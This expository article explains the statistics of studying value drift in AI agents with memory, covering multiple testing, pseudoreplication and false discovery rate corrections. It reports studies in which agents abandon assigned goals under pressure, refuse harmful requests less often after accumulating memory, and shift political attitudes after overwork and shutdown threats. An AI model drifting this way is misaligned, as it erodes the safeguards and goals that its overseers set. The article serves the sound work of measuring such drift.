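# Multiple testing and preregistration in studies of value drift in AI agents

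## What a value-drift study measures and the statistics it needs

Value drift is a lasting change in an AI agent's values, persona or refusals caused by its accumulated memory, experience or learning. It matters because safety tests run before release examine an agent with an empty memory. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that agents' rule violations tended to increase as they worked, and concluded that an initial compliance check is not enough. To measure drift, researchers question the same agents repeatedly, often about dozens of values and traits. Some of those scores will change by chance alone, so a study needs statistics that can distinguish drift from chance.

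### Agents with memory

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text and keeps nothing afterwards. An agent is a language model that a developer has equipped to act. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists reasoning, planning, perception, memory and tool use as the typical equipment, and divides memory into formation, evolution and retrieval. In formation, the system selects information from recent events that may be useful later. In evolution, it merges new entries with old ones, resolves contradictions and deletes entries that are no longer useful. In retrieval, it can fetch entries relevant to the task and add them to the model's input before acting. Memory can also consist of changes to the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, but most experiments on drift use stored text and leave the parameters unchanged.

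Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, gives the example of a debugging assistant that works on one codebase over many sessions. Memory saves it from rereading the same README and retrying fixes that have already failed. But memory can also lead to drift, because the agent's decisions determine what it stores, what it stores shapes its next decisions, and one bad entry can affect many later steps.

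"Value drift" can also mean change between successive versions of a model during its training, as in *Value Drifts* (2025). The developer causes that change, and it happens before anyone uses the agent. The word "value" does not imply an inner life here. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for persona drift in long coding sessions, defines drift as a change in observable answers relative to a matched reference, and expressly does not assume that the model has a lasting identity.

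### How researchers look for drift

The basic instrument is a set of probes, which are fixed questions or small tasks that each reveal something about a value, a trait or a readiness to refuse. Researchers give the agent the probes at the start, let it work, and then give it the same probes again. Each value, persona trait or refusal category they score repeatedly this way is a tracked dimension. As a side effect, an agent with memory may store the questions too. Ding and colleagues avoid this by taking a snapshot of a coding session, giving the probe to a copy and discarding the copy.

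The agent's free-text answers then have to be converted into numbers. For large batteries, the scoring is usually done by another language model, called a judge model. The judge in *ContextEcho*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gives 3 to an answer in full assistant style and 0 to one with none of that style, and is not told whether the answer came from a real session or from the control. A comparison between judges gave a correlation of 0.75 but a kappa of only 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Judges with this level of agreement put answers in much the same order but often give different scores, so some of the movement in a drift score comes from the judge.

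A change in answers between the first and second probing does not by itself establish drift. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to several chatbots over 25 days. The chatbots gave different answers to an identical prompt even on the same day, and changing the order of the questions increased the differences. For Gemini, Sonnet and two settings of Opus, answers about presidential actions differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points after 25 days, only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than on the first day. For Mistral, the difference reached 1.0 because the system behind it had changed.

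Researchers who study a single group before and after could mistake any of these for an effect of memory, so they need a comparison group. The running example is an experiment with two arms. Agents in the memory arm keep their memory from session to session, while agents in the reset arm do the same work on the same days but have their memory wiped after each session. A change of system then affects both arms alike, and only the difference between them counts as evidence about memory. The unit is the agent run, meaning one independently started agent that researchers assign to an arm, follow through the study and count once in the statistics. An agent that answers fifty probes is still one run, because all fifty answers draw on the same memory.

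*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether private preferences in memory, such as impatience, affect professional tasks where they don't belong. Any memory might alter an agent's choices, so the study compared three conditions: no memory, neutral memories of matching length and format, and memories that carried the preference. Across eight models, critical settings flipped to worse values at rates of 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and 0.38 to 0.83 with biased ones. Only the gap between those rates is due to the content of the memories. The rates are a worst case because the team refined its scenarios over four rounds to produce as much drift as possible.

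### Two claims of drift

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) had agents manage a simulated stock portfolio. The instructions gave the agent a goal, such as minimising carbon emissions, and news items and emails then pushed it towards the opposite goal, in this case profit. The drift score is the share of the budget that went into goal-aligned stocks in a baseline run without pressure, minus the same share under pressure. If those shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2. When the instructions stated the goal plainly, scores over 20 random seeds ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was to minimise emissions. A more forceful instruction reduced the scores significantly.

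Arike and colleagues set this score to zero whenever the pressured agent did better than its baseline, before averaging. Upward and downward chance variation therefore cannot cancel out, so an agent with erratic trades and no drift would still average above zero. This effect could explain a score of 0.03, but not scores near 0.9.

The models tested were from 2024, and the result only partly holds for newer ones. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models and the older GPT-4o-mini, and found essentially no drift over 30 steps except in GPT-4o-mini. But when newer models took over a trading history in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued in the same direction. In both studies the prompt set the goal, so they measure adherence to an assigned goal more than values the agent already had.

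In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) placed political texts of up to 80,000 words in Grok-4's context, the input that a model reads before it answers. Grok-4 changed its stance on political questions 27.2% of the time, a figure that pools conservative and progressive reading. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) wrongly reported that this happened after Grok-4 was "trained on" 80,000 words of conservative political philosophy, although it mentions further down that the drift occurred without parameter updates. Training would have altered the model itself, whereas a text in context affects only the exchange that contains it.

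Each model chose whether to support or oppose statements drawn from 51 survey questions, read a text, and chose again. The other five models changed between 6.7% and 18.4% of their answers. These percentages include any answers that a model would have changed if asked twice without reading anything. The direction of the changes is better evidence because answers moved towards the politics of the text, which random changes would not do. Geng and colleagues measured the shift immediately after the reading and leave open how long it lasts, so their result meets the "lasting" part of the definition of value drift only if later work shows that the shift persists.

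Percentages from different drift studies rarely measure the same thing. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), which studied simulated personas in conversation, found drift in 1.9% of personas with GPT-4o and 6.4% with Gemma-4-E4B under its stricter scoring. It compared each persona's first two conversations with its complete history, which includes those two, and this overlap pulls the measured change towards zero.

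### How the number of dimensions grows

The trading experiment measures one contrast, profit against emissions, and the reading experiment another, left against right. A study of an agent's overall character needs a longer list of things to measure. *ValueBench* (2024) takes its values from psychological questionnaires on personality, beliefs about society and general value theory, and includes the sub-values under each value. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) builds a hierarchy of values from real conversations with a language model. *ContextEcho* has 25 questions on persona in five categories, and *SORRY-Bench* (2024) provides a taxonomy of requests for studying refusals.

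According to *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), one coding agent's refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45% after it had accumulated memory, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Overall rates like these don't show which kinds of harmful instructions the agent stopped refusing. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore reports attack success by category, before and after the agent gathers experience.

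The number of comparisons grows with each dimension, model and time point a study adds. A team that tracks 20 values, 15 persona traits and 25 refusal categories has 60 dimensions. With three models and four later time points, it has 60 × 3 × 4 = 720 comparisons to make between the arms. *ContextEcho* has 25 probes, 12 positions, 23 models and two arms, so its full grid has room for 13,800 scored answers. Each comparison a team tests is another chance of a false positive, which means concluding that a dimension has drifted when it has not.

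### The statistical terms

Suppose one probe in the running example tests honesty. A user asks for praise of a business plan with an obvious flaw, and a judge model scores the agent's candour from 0 to 10. Each arm has 20 agent runs. After 30 sessions, the average score has fallen by 0.9 in the memory arm and 0.4 in the reset arm.

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that there is no effect. For the honesty probe, this means that memory makes no difference, so the marks may change, but on average they would change by the same amount in both arms.

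The *standardized effect size d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation among individual runs. If the changes in the honesty mark have a standard deviation of 1.0 within each arm, d is (0.9 − 0.4) / 1.0 = 0.5. *DRIFTLENS* (2026), a study of how stored user memories alter a model's reasoning on open-ended questions, reports values of roughly 0.35 to 0.98 across models. These values apply to another experiment only if its d is based on the same kind of spread. Averaging many probes per run, for example, reduces the spread and makes d larger.

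The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. For the honesty probe, a standard t-test gives a p-value of about 0.12, so if memory had no effect, about 12 in 100 such experiments would still show a gap at least this wide in one direction or the other. This is not the probability that memory has no effect. A p-value also applies only to the null hypothesis being tested. Geng and colleagues report a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²⁵ for their reading and research tasks, where the null hypothesis is that four models change their answers equally often. This is overwhelming evidence that the models differ in how often they change their answers, but the association is modest (0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1).

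The *significance level* is the threshold at or below which a p-value leads researchers to reject the null hypothesis. By convention it is often 0.05. At that level, the team would not declare that honesty had drifted. If memory had no effect, the team would wrongly declare drift on this probe in 5% of experiments.

*Statistical power* is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when an effect of a given size exists. If memory shifts the honesty mark by d = 0.5, an experiment with 20 runs per arm will detect the shift only about a third of the time, so the p-value of 0.12 is poor evidence that honesty is stable. Raising power to 80% for that effect requires 64 runs per arm. It would require about 130 at the low end of the *DRIFTLENS* range (d = 0.35) and 18 at the high end (d = 0.98).

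A team that tests many dimensions has to decide which error rate to limit, and over which family of tests, meaning the set of tests it controls together. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. If a study tests 60 dimensions and memory affects none of them, this is the probability that the team reports drift in at least one. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the dimensions declared to have drifted, counted as zero when the team declares none. If a study holds the FDR at 10%, this share would average at most 10% over many such studies.

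### Confirmatory and exploratory analysis

A confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis that the researchers fixed in advance. An exploratory analysis looks for hypotheses in the data. If the team writes down before the first session that memory will lower the honesty mark, and then tests that prediction, the analysis is confirmatory. If the team looks through all 60 dimensions, notices that modesty has moved furthest and tests modesty, the analysis is exploratory, even if the formula and data are the same. The p-value for modesty no longer has its ordinary meaning, because the team picked that dimension for its large difference.

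Published drift studies contain both kinds, and readers cannot always tell them apart without a preregistration, a time-stamped record of the study's plan. Arike and colleagues report that pressure works best when the messages appeal to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, a pattern they say they noticed while designing the experiments. Geng and colleagues studied the effect of reading length on two conservative and two progressive topics, which they selected from those that had already produced observable changes. Their curves can suggest how a shift grows with more reading on those four topics, but not its typical size across all 14, because topics that had produced no observable change could not be selected.

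## How false drift accumulates as more dimensions are tracked

From here on, the running example is a hypothetical experiment with fixed numbers. A team tracks 60 dimensions: 30 values, 12 persona traits and 18 refusal categories. It runs 128 agents for 30 sessions each, with 64 in the memory arm and 64 in the reset arm. For each dimension, it compares the average change in the two arms using a t-test at a significance level of 0.05. This would be a respectable design for a single dimension, with 80% power to detect a shift of d = 0.5.

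### Sixty tests and no drift

Suppose memory affects none of the 60 dimensions. Each test still has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the team should expect 60 × 0.05 = 3 of them. If the tests are independent, the probability that all 60 avoid a false positive is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046. The family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive, is therefore 1 − 0.046 = 95.4%. A team that reports every result that passes the 0.05 threshold would nearly always report some false drift.

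Three false positives is the average, but about 18% of such studies would produce five or more. They can appear on any dimension and in either direction. One study might appear to show that memory makes agents less modest, more deferential and quicker to refuse medical questions, but an exact repeat would probably produce a different list of changes.

With three models, the team has 180 tests and should expect 9 false positives. The chance of getting none is about 1 in 10,000. But requiring a positive result in all three models offers some protection. A given dimension produces false positives in all three with probability 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, so with 60 dimensions fewer than 1 study in 100 would contain such a case. The team loses this protection if it reports a dimension with a positive result in only one model as a peculiarity of that model.

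Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, ran 60 tests at once, though they were not studying drift. They examined how changes in twelve features of a prompt, such as the amount of redundant information in it, related to performance on five kinds of reasoning task. Eleven of the 60 associations passed the 0.05 threshold, and only two remained after a correction that limits the false discovery rate. About three would be expected to pass by chance if there were no real associations. If the tests were independent, it would be reasonable to conclude that most of the eleven are real and that the correction was too strict, but a count of eleven is much less surprising if the tests are correlated.

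### Dimensions that move together

Scores for an agent's character are unlikely to be independent. An agent that happens to become curt will probably lose marks for warmth, patience and humour. In an extreme case, the 60 dimensions would form six blocks of ten, and the ten dimensions in each block would always move together. The team's 60 tests would then amount to only six independent ones, and the chance of at least one false positive would fall from 95.4% to 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26.5%.

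The expected number of false positives is still 3. Each dimension has a 5% chance of passing whatever the others do, and averages add up in the same way whether or not the dimensions are related. What changes is how the false positives are distributed over studies:

| False positives in one study | 60 independent dimensions | Six blocks of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% of studies | 73.5% of studies |
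| 1 to 9 | 95.3% | 0% |
| 10 or more | 0.1% | 26.5% |

Most studies with blocks report no false drifts, but about one in four reports ten or more at once. If the ten traits in one block are the warm and sociable ones, a false drift can make all ten appear to decline, and readers would naturally conclude that memory had made the agents colder. Because the ten traits always move together, their declines are no stronger evidence than a single decline, though a reader who would accept one odd result as chance might not accept ten in the same direction.

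Real batteries fall between the two columns. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives one reason to expect substantial correlation. Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same responses under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and recorded how the model's internal activity differed. The experiment covered medicine, finance, extreme sports and code. The directions of difference in any two subjects overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.0008 expected by chance. If something moved such a model along the shared direction, it could change in many respects at once. The result comes from a single model, and Nadaf's interventions concerned training, not memory, so researchers can't use it to predict how large the correlations in their own drift study will be.

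The team can estimate the correlations between changes on different dimensions from its own data by checking, within each arm, whether agents that changed more on one dimension also changed more on another. If they did, the two tests will tend to produce false positives together.

### Counting answers instead of agents

The arithmetic so far assumes that every test really has a 5% error rate. A common mistake can raise that rate several times over.

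Suppose each agent answers 100 questions on every dimension. A sound analysis averages them into one score per agent and compares the 64 scores in one arm with the 64 in the other. But a researcher may instead enter all 6,400 answers per arm into the t-test as if each came from a separate agent. Statisticians call this pseudoreplication. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) compares it to an experiment in which one participant reads 40 sentences, which produces 40 observations but still only one participant. An agent's 100 answers are related in the same way, because they all draw on one memory.

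The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, measures how strong this relation is. It is the share of the total variation in answers that lies between agents, as opposed to within them. A value of 0 means that two answers from one agent are no more alike than answers from two different agents, and a value of 1 means that each agent always gives the same answer. The cost of ignoring it follows from a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to model evaluation:

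design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers per agent. The design effect is the true variance of an average divided by the variance the naive calculation assumes. With 100 answers and a ρ of only 0.05, it is 1 + 0.05 × 99 = 5.95.

The standard error, which is the typical chance error in an average, is the square root of the variance, so the naive standard error is too small by a factor of √5.95, or about 2.44. A difference between the arms counts as drift at the 0.05 level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. With the naive standard error, that threshold is only 1.96 / 2.44 = 0.80 true standard errors, and chance alone produces a difference that large about 42% of the time. Over 60 dimensions, this gives about 25 false positives instead of 3.

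This calculation applies the same ρ to both arms, but wiping the memory may make the answers in the reset arm less alike. Even if the answers in that arm were completely independent, the error rate would still be about 29% per test, or nearly 18 false positives.

The 0.05 is an assumption, and published correlations for language models are often far higher. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports values from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for agents. Those values seem to describe repeated attempts at the same query, which should resemble each other more than one agent's answers to 100 different questions, so they can't replace an estimate from the drift study itself. But if ρ were 0.304 in the running example, the error rate would be about 73% per test.

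Repeated scoring by a judge model creates the same problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found intraclass correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 when models rated the same item ten times on one benchmark. The ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. More ratings would hardly have helped, because the equivalent number of independent ratings can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 when the correlation ρ is 0.50. In the running example, 100 answers at ρ = 0.05 carry as much information as about 17 independent ones, and asking one agent more questions could never raise that number above 20. A team with money left over should usually start more agents instead of asking the same ones more questions.

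Accounting for clustering does not always change a study's conclusions. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) checked its results with standard errors that treated the three draws from each trial as related, and every count of significant settings stayed the same or rose. The design effect can't exceed 3 with three draws per trial, but it can reach 100 with 100 answers per agent.

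The unit also depends on the claim. In the running example, the unit is the agent run and 128 runs are enough for a claim about one model, but a claim about language models in general needs the model as its unit. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50 clusters, and estimates that with 11 to 20 models a nominal 5% test has a real error rate of 8% to 12%. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, results from fewer than five models should be treated as descriptions of those models. A drift study with three models therefore cannot support a statistical claim about models it did not test, however many sessions it runs.

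Correcting for multiple testing does not fix any of this, because every such correction assumes that the p-values are valid. Suppose the team lowers its threshold sixtyfold, from 0.05 to about 0.0008. If the p-values were valid, the expected number of false positives would fall from 3 to 0.05. But if the team treats the 6,400 answers per arm as independent, each test would still have an error rate of about 17%, and the team would still expect about ten false positives.

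### Why the reported shifts are too large

Even when the unit of analysis is right and some drift is real, the dimensions that pass the significance threshold misrepresent its size. With 64 agents per arm, the standard error of d is about √(2/64) = 0.18. An observed difference must be nearly twice that, or above about d = 0.35, to pass.

Suppose memory lowers an agent's honesty by d = 0.1. The test will reach significance only about 9% of the time, and when it does, the reported shift must be at least 0.35 in size, 3.5 times the true shift. The average reported size would be a little over 0.4. Roughly one in 15 significant results would also have the wrong sign, so the team would report that memory makes agents more honest when it makes them slightly less so. If the true shift were 0.5, most experiments would detect it and the average significant result would be about 0.56, only a mild exaggeration.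 The distortion is worst for small effects because they reach significance only when sampling error is large.

If memory shifted all 60 dimensions by 0.1, the team would declare drift in about five of them and describe each as moderate. A reader would conclude that memory strongly affects five traits and does not affect the other 55, when it affects all of them slightly. For any given one of the five, a second team that repeated the experiment at the same size would most likely not find drift.

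Selecting questions can have a similar effect. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad example, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Nadaf notes that the share of misaligned answers in their work was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a preregistered set of 48. The gap need not be due to chance, since the eight may provoke more misalignment than most questions do. But someone who knew only the 20% would overestimate how often such a model misbehaves.

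### Counting the tests in the overwork study

In February 2026 Alex Imas, Andrew Hall and Jeremy Nguyen published *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, an experiment on whether working conditions alter the political attitudes that agents express. Each agent had to summarise a technical document as "Worker C" in a team of four. The researchers varied four factors:

- *Work.* Half the agents had their summaries accepted quickly, with clear feedback. For the other half, the manager rejected adequate work through five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong.
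- *Pay.* Everyone received the same, or pay differed according to performance, according to a coin flip, or in favour of a human-operated system.
- *Manager.* The manager was either respectful or curt.
- *Stakes.* Half the agents heard that low performers might be "shut down and replaced".

Afterwards every agent answered a survey that measured six attitudes on a scale from 1 to 7: the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, critique of inequality, unions, meritocracy, and what companies owe to their AI models. The main experiment had 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the researchers ran the Sonnet part three times. Each session used a separately started agent, so the session is an appropriate unit of analysis.

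Three models, four factors and six attitudes make 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 comparisons, and at the 0.05 level 3.6 would be significant by chance. That count is a minimum, because pay had four versions, and comparing each unequal version with equal pay brings the total to 108 comparisons and 5.4 expected false positives. The researchers also looked at the separate statements behind the legitimacy score and at the words agents used in tweets and opinion pieces. The post mentions neither preregistration nor a correction for multiple testing. ThePrint later described the results as pending publication. In a Fortune interview carried in Spanish by Infobae's *La sociedad necesita una reestructuración radical* (2026), Imas said that the models and conclusions are out of date by the time a journal publishes such work.

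The main finding was that repetitive, rejected work lowered the agents' belief in the system's legitimacy in all three models. The effect was largest in Sonnet (d = −0.6). Sonnet alone also showed more support for redistribution and unions, more criticism of inequality, and a stronger belief that AI companies owe their models fair treatment. Pay and the manager's manner made no large difference.

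Running 72 tests does little to weaken the finding on legitimacy. If the researchers divided the sessions evenly, each of the five model runs had 368 agents under each kind of work. Even in a single run, a d of 0.6 would then be about eight standard errors from zero, and a strict correction for 72 tests raises the threshold for significance only from about 2 standard errors to about 3.4. Agreement between the models also supports the finding. If the fall was significant in each of them, the chance of such agreement in any of the 24 combinations of factor and attitude would be below 1 in 1,000 without real effects.

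There is also some evidence that the researchers expected the effect of grinding work. Infobae reports that Nguyen suggested workload as a cause before Hall and Imas designed the experiment. Hall called the effect "one of our hypotheses" in an interview with Gilson (2026), *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*. Both accounts date from after the results, and Hall's phrase doesn't specify how many other hypotheses there were.

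A statistically significant result can still be small. The shifts in legitimacy were about 2% to 5% of the scale, or at most about a third of a point. A shift of that size gives a d of 0.6 only if the standard deviation of the agents' answers is about half a point. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* warns that language models often give less varied answers than people do, which raises statistical power but reduces practical significance. By the usual convention for people, 0.6 is a medium to large effect, but here it reflects a small but consistent shift.

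The four extra shifts in Sonnet are more open to doubt. Attitudes to unions, redistribution and inequality are likely to go together, and the same agents answered all the questions, so a chance difference in one could easily appear in the others. The four results therefore don't confirm each other independently. They may still be genuine, since an agent that doubts the system could well favour unions too.

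It is also doubtful that the other models differ from Sonnet in this respect. Sonnet had three rounds of data and about three times as many sessions as either of them. If the sessions were divided evenly, a shift of d = 0.08 would be significant in Sonnet, while GPT-5.2 or Gemini would need about 0.14. The same shift of 0.1 in all three models could therefore look specific to Sonnet. Comparing the models would require testing the difference between their shifts directly. The researchers could check whether Sonnet's own shifts are stable by testing each of its three rounds separately. If an attitude didn't really change, the chance of a significant shift in the same direction in all three rounds is about 1 in 32,000.

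Running more tests produces more false positives, so it doesn't undermine the finding that pay and treatment had no large effects. That finding depends on statistical power. With hundreds of sessions per condition, the experiment would probably have detected an effect close in size to that of repetitive work, but it cannot rule out small effects.

A follow-up with 320 sessions is the most relevant part for value drift, because the main survey came straight after the task and could not show whether a shift lasts. Agents wrote a short note to a future instance of themselves, and new agents then worked under the easy conditions. The notes rarely mentioned politics, but new agents that inherited notes from repetitive work still expressed more radical attitudes on average than the easy conditions alone would explain.

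Imas, Hall and Nguyen rightly call this result preliminary. Even if all 320 sessions had gone into one comparison of 160 against 160, only differences above about d = 0.22 would have been significant, so a weak inherited effect would reach significance only if the sample overestimated it. Also, if several new agents read the same note, they share a memory, so the analysis should count notes instead of agents.

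## Corrections for a fixed list of tracked dimensions

A team that names its dimensions before the study knows how many tests it will run and can set a stricter significance threshold to account for them. How much stricter depends on which error rate the team wants to limit and how the tests are related.

Suppose ten of the 60 tests in the running example have p-values below 0.05. That is well above the three expected by chance, but the count does not show which drifts, if any, are real. The table lists the ten p-values in order, with the threshold for each under four corrections at the 5% level.

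| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) | Benjamini-Yekutieli (BY) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.00083 | 0.00083 | 0.00083 | 0.00018 |
| 2 | 0.0007 | 0.00083 | 0.00085 | 0.00167 | 0.00036 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.00083 | 0.00086 | 0.00250 | 0.00053 |
| 4 | 0.0036 | 0.00083 | 0.00088 | 0.00333 | 0.00071 |
| 5 | 0.0040 | 0.00083 | 0.00089 | 0.00417 | 0.00089 |
| 6 | 0.0090 | 0.00083 | 0.00091 | 0.00500 | 0.00107 |
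| 7 | 0.0140 | 0.00083 | 0.00093 | 0.00583 | 0.00125 |
| 8 | 0.0210 | 0.00083 | 0.00094 | 0.00667 | 0.00142 |
| 9 | 0.0330 | 0.00083 | 0.00096 | 0.00750 | 0.00160 |
| 10 | 0.0460 | 0.00083 | 0.00098 | 0.00833 | 0.00178 |
| Drifts declared | 10 if uncorrected | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 60 tests, the threshold is 0.05/60, or about 0.00083, and only the two smallest p-values meet it. The correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%.

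A dimension that has not drifted passes with probability at most 0.05/60. The probability that at least one of several events occurs can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, so across 60 dimensions, the probability that any undrifted dimension passes is at most 0.05. As MIT's *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* (2015) points out, this argument doesn't assume the tests are independent, so the correction works however they are related. It also works whichever dimensions have drifted.

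The Bonferroni correction lowers the running example's power to detect a shift of d = 0.5 from 80% to about 28%. Part of that loss is unnecessary when dimensions move together. If none of the 60 dimensions has drifted and all are independent, the family-wise error rate under Bonferroni is 4.9%, close to the 5% allowed. If the dimensions instead form six independent blocks of ten, and those within each block always move together, the rate is only 0.5%, so the threshold is about ten times stricter than it needs to be.

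A very small study may be unable to meet the threshold because, as the MIT notes warn, some tests have a smallest possible p-value. Suppose a team has four runs in each arm and calculates its p-values by reassigning the runs to the arms in every possible way. Eight runs can form two groups of four in 70 ways, so a two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/70, or about 0.029. That is above the Bonferroni threshold for 60 dimensions, so no drift could pass, however large.

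Sture Holm published an improvement on the Bonferroni correction in 1979. The team compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/60, the next with 0.05/59, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Here 0.0002 and 0.0007 pass but 0.0019 exceeds its threshold of 0.05/58, or about 0.00086, so the team declares two drifts, as with Bonferroni. A third p-value of 0.00085 would have passed under Holm's method but not under Bonferroni.

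Holm's rule also limits the family-wise error rate to 5%, however the p-values depend on one another. Suppose 40 of the 60 dimensions have not drifted. Before the team mistakenly declares drift in one of those 40, it can have declared drift in at most the 20 that did drift, so the threshold for the first mistake is at most 0.05/40. A mistake therefore requires at least one of the 40 to have a p-value of 0.05/40 or less, which happens with probability at most 40 × 0.05/40 = 5%.

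Holm's method detects every drift that Bonferroni detects and sometimes more, under the same assumptions, so a team that only needs a list of drifts has no reason to use Bonferroni. The gain is small unless drift is widespread, because the threshold doubles only after the team has declared 30 drifts.

### Benjamini-Hochberg

Limiting the chance of even one false positive makes sense when one mistake would invalidate the conclusion. For example, if a developer will hold back an agent when any of its refusal categories has weakened, a single false positive could hold it back without good reason. A team shortlisting dimensions for a second experiment can accept some false positives if most of the list is sound. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed its method for this kind of screening, and for overall conclusions that would survive a few errors.

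For the 60 dimensions, the BH procedure at 5% has four steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank i a threshold of i × 0.05/60.
3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value meets its threshold.
4. Declare drift in that dimension and in every dimension with a smaller p-value.

The fourth p-value in the list, 0.0036, misses its threshold of 0.0033. The fifth, 0.0040, meets its threshold of 0.0042, and none of the later ones meet theirs. The team therefore declares all five significant, including the fourth. Statisticians call this a step-up rule because it in effect starts from the largest p-value and stops at the first one that meets its threshold, whereas Holm's method starts from the smallest and stops at the first one that misses.

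The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can accept a dimension that failed its own comparison because it chooses one cut-off for the whole list. With a cut-off of 0.05, the team should expect at most 60 × 0.05 = 3 false positives. It would declare ten drifts, so an estimated 30% could be false. A cut-off of 0.0036 gives at most 60 × 0.0036 = 0.216 expected false positives among four drifts, or 5.4%, and a cut-off of 0.0040 gives 0.24 among five, or 4.8%. Benjamini and Hochberg showed that their procedure picks the cut-off that declares the most drifts while keeping this estimate at or below 5%. Here that cut-off is 0.0040, so the dimension with a p-value of 0.0036 is accepted.

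Benjamini and Hochberg proved that, for independent tests, their procedure (BH) keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5%. When some drift is real, the bound is lower, at 5% multiplied by the share of the 60 dimensions that have not drifted. If none has drifted, every declared drift is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. BH therefore produces at least one false alarm in at most 5% of studies in which memory has no effect.

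The family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate differ when some dimensions really drift. Suppose 20 dimensions drift so strongly that the team always detects them, 40 do not drift, and the tests are independent. With BH at the 5% level, the p-value cut-off will be at least 20 × 0.05/60 = 0.0167, and about half of such studies will report at least one false drift. But the false discovery rate is only 40/60 × 5% = 3.3%, because each study also reports the 20 real drifts.

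Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated the method with a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. One family of results contained 15 comparisons of cardiac and other events, and the p-value for lower mortality was 0.0095. Three results, one on allergic reactions and two on bleeding, fall below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033, but mortality does not. Mortality has the fourth-smallest p-value, so its BH threshold is 4 × 0.05/15 = 0.0133, and the result is significant under BH.

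Mortality passes here only because of the other three results. If the trial had not measured them, mortality would have had the smallest p-value of 12 comparisons, its threshold would have been 0.0042, and none of the 12 would have passed. Similarly, strong evidence that memory makes agents less modest would make it easier to declare that memory makes them less honest. Whether one dimension passes therefore depends on which tests the team puts in the same family.

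### What a 5% false discovery rate guarantees

BH keeps the average share of false positives among the declared drifts at or below 5% over repetitions of the whole study. That share may be zero in most repetitions and large in a few, so BH does not guarantee that at most 5% of the drifts declared in this study are false. For the five drifts in the running example, such a guarantee would mean that none is false, since a single false positive would already be 20% of them.

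The average false share is most misleading when memory affects none of the dimensions. In 95% of repetitions the team declares no drift, which counts as a false share of zero. In the other 5% it declares one or more drifts, all of them false. The average is 5%, but the false share in each repetition is either 0% or 100%. Benjamini and Hochberg note that for this reason no method can limit the false share in every study.

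When some dimensions have really drifted, the share of declared drifts that are false varies less from study to study, but a single study can still exceed the average. In the earlier case with 20 strong drifts and 40 unaffected dimensions, about one study in six would declare two or more false drifts, which is at least 9% of all the drifts it declares.

Among studies that find something, the average share of false findings can be higher than 5%, because it equals the false discovery rate divided by the probability of declaring any drift. If drift is so rare and weak that the team declares something in only one repetition out of ten, a false discovery rate of 5% is compatible with an average false share of 50% in those repetitions. When a study is almost certain to find something, the average false share is close to the false discovery rate.

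Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) came close to the misreading in *Incoherent Values?*, which tested whether language models have coherent preferences. They took statements about the state of the world and had a model write seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. After checks, 100 of these "ladders" remained. The tested models then chose between each version and 30 fixed comparison statements, with 20 trials per pair. A model with coherent preferences should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one.

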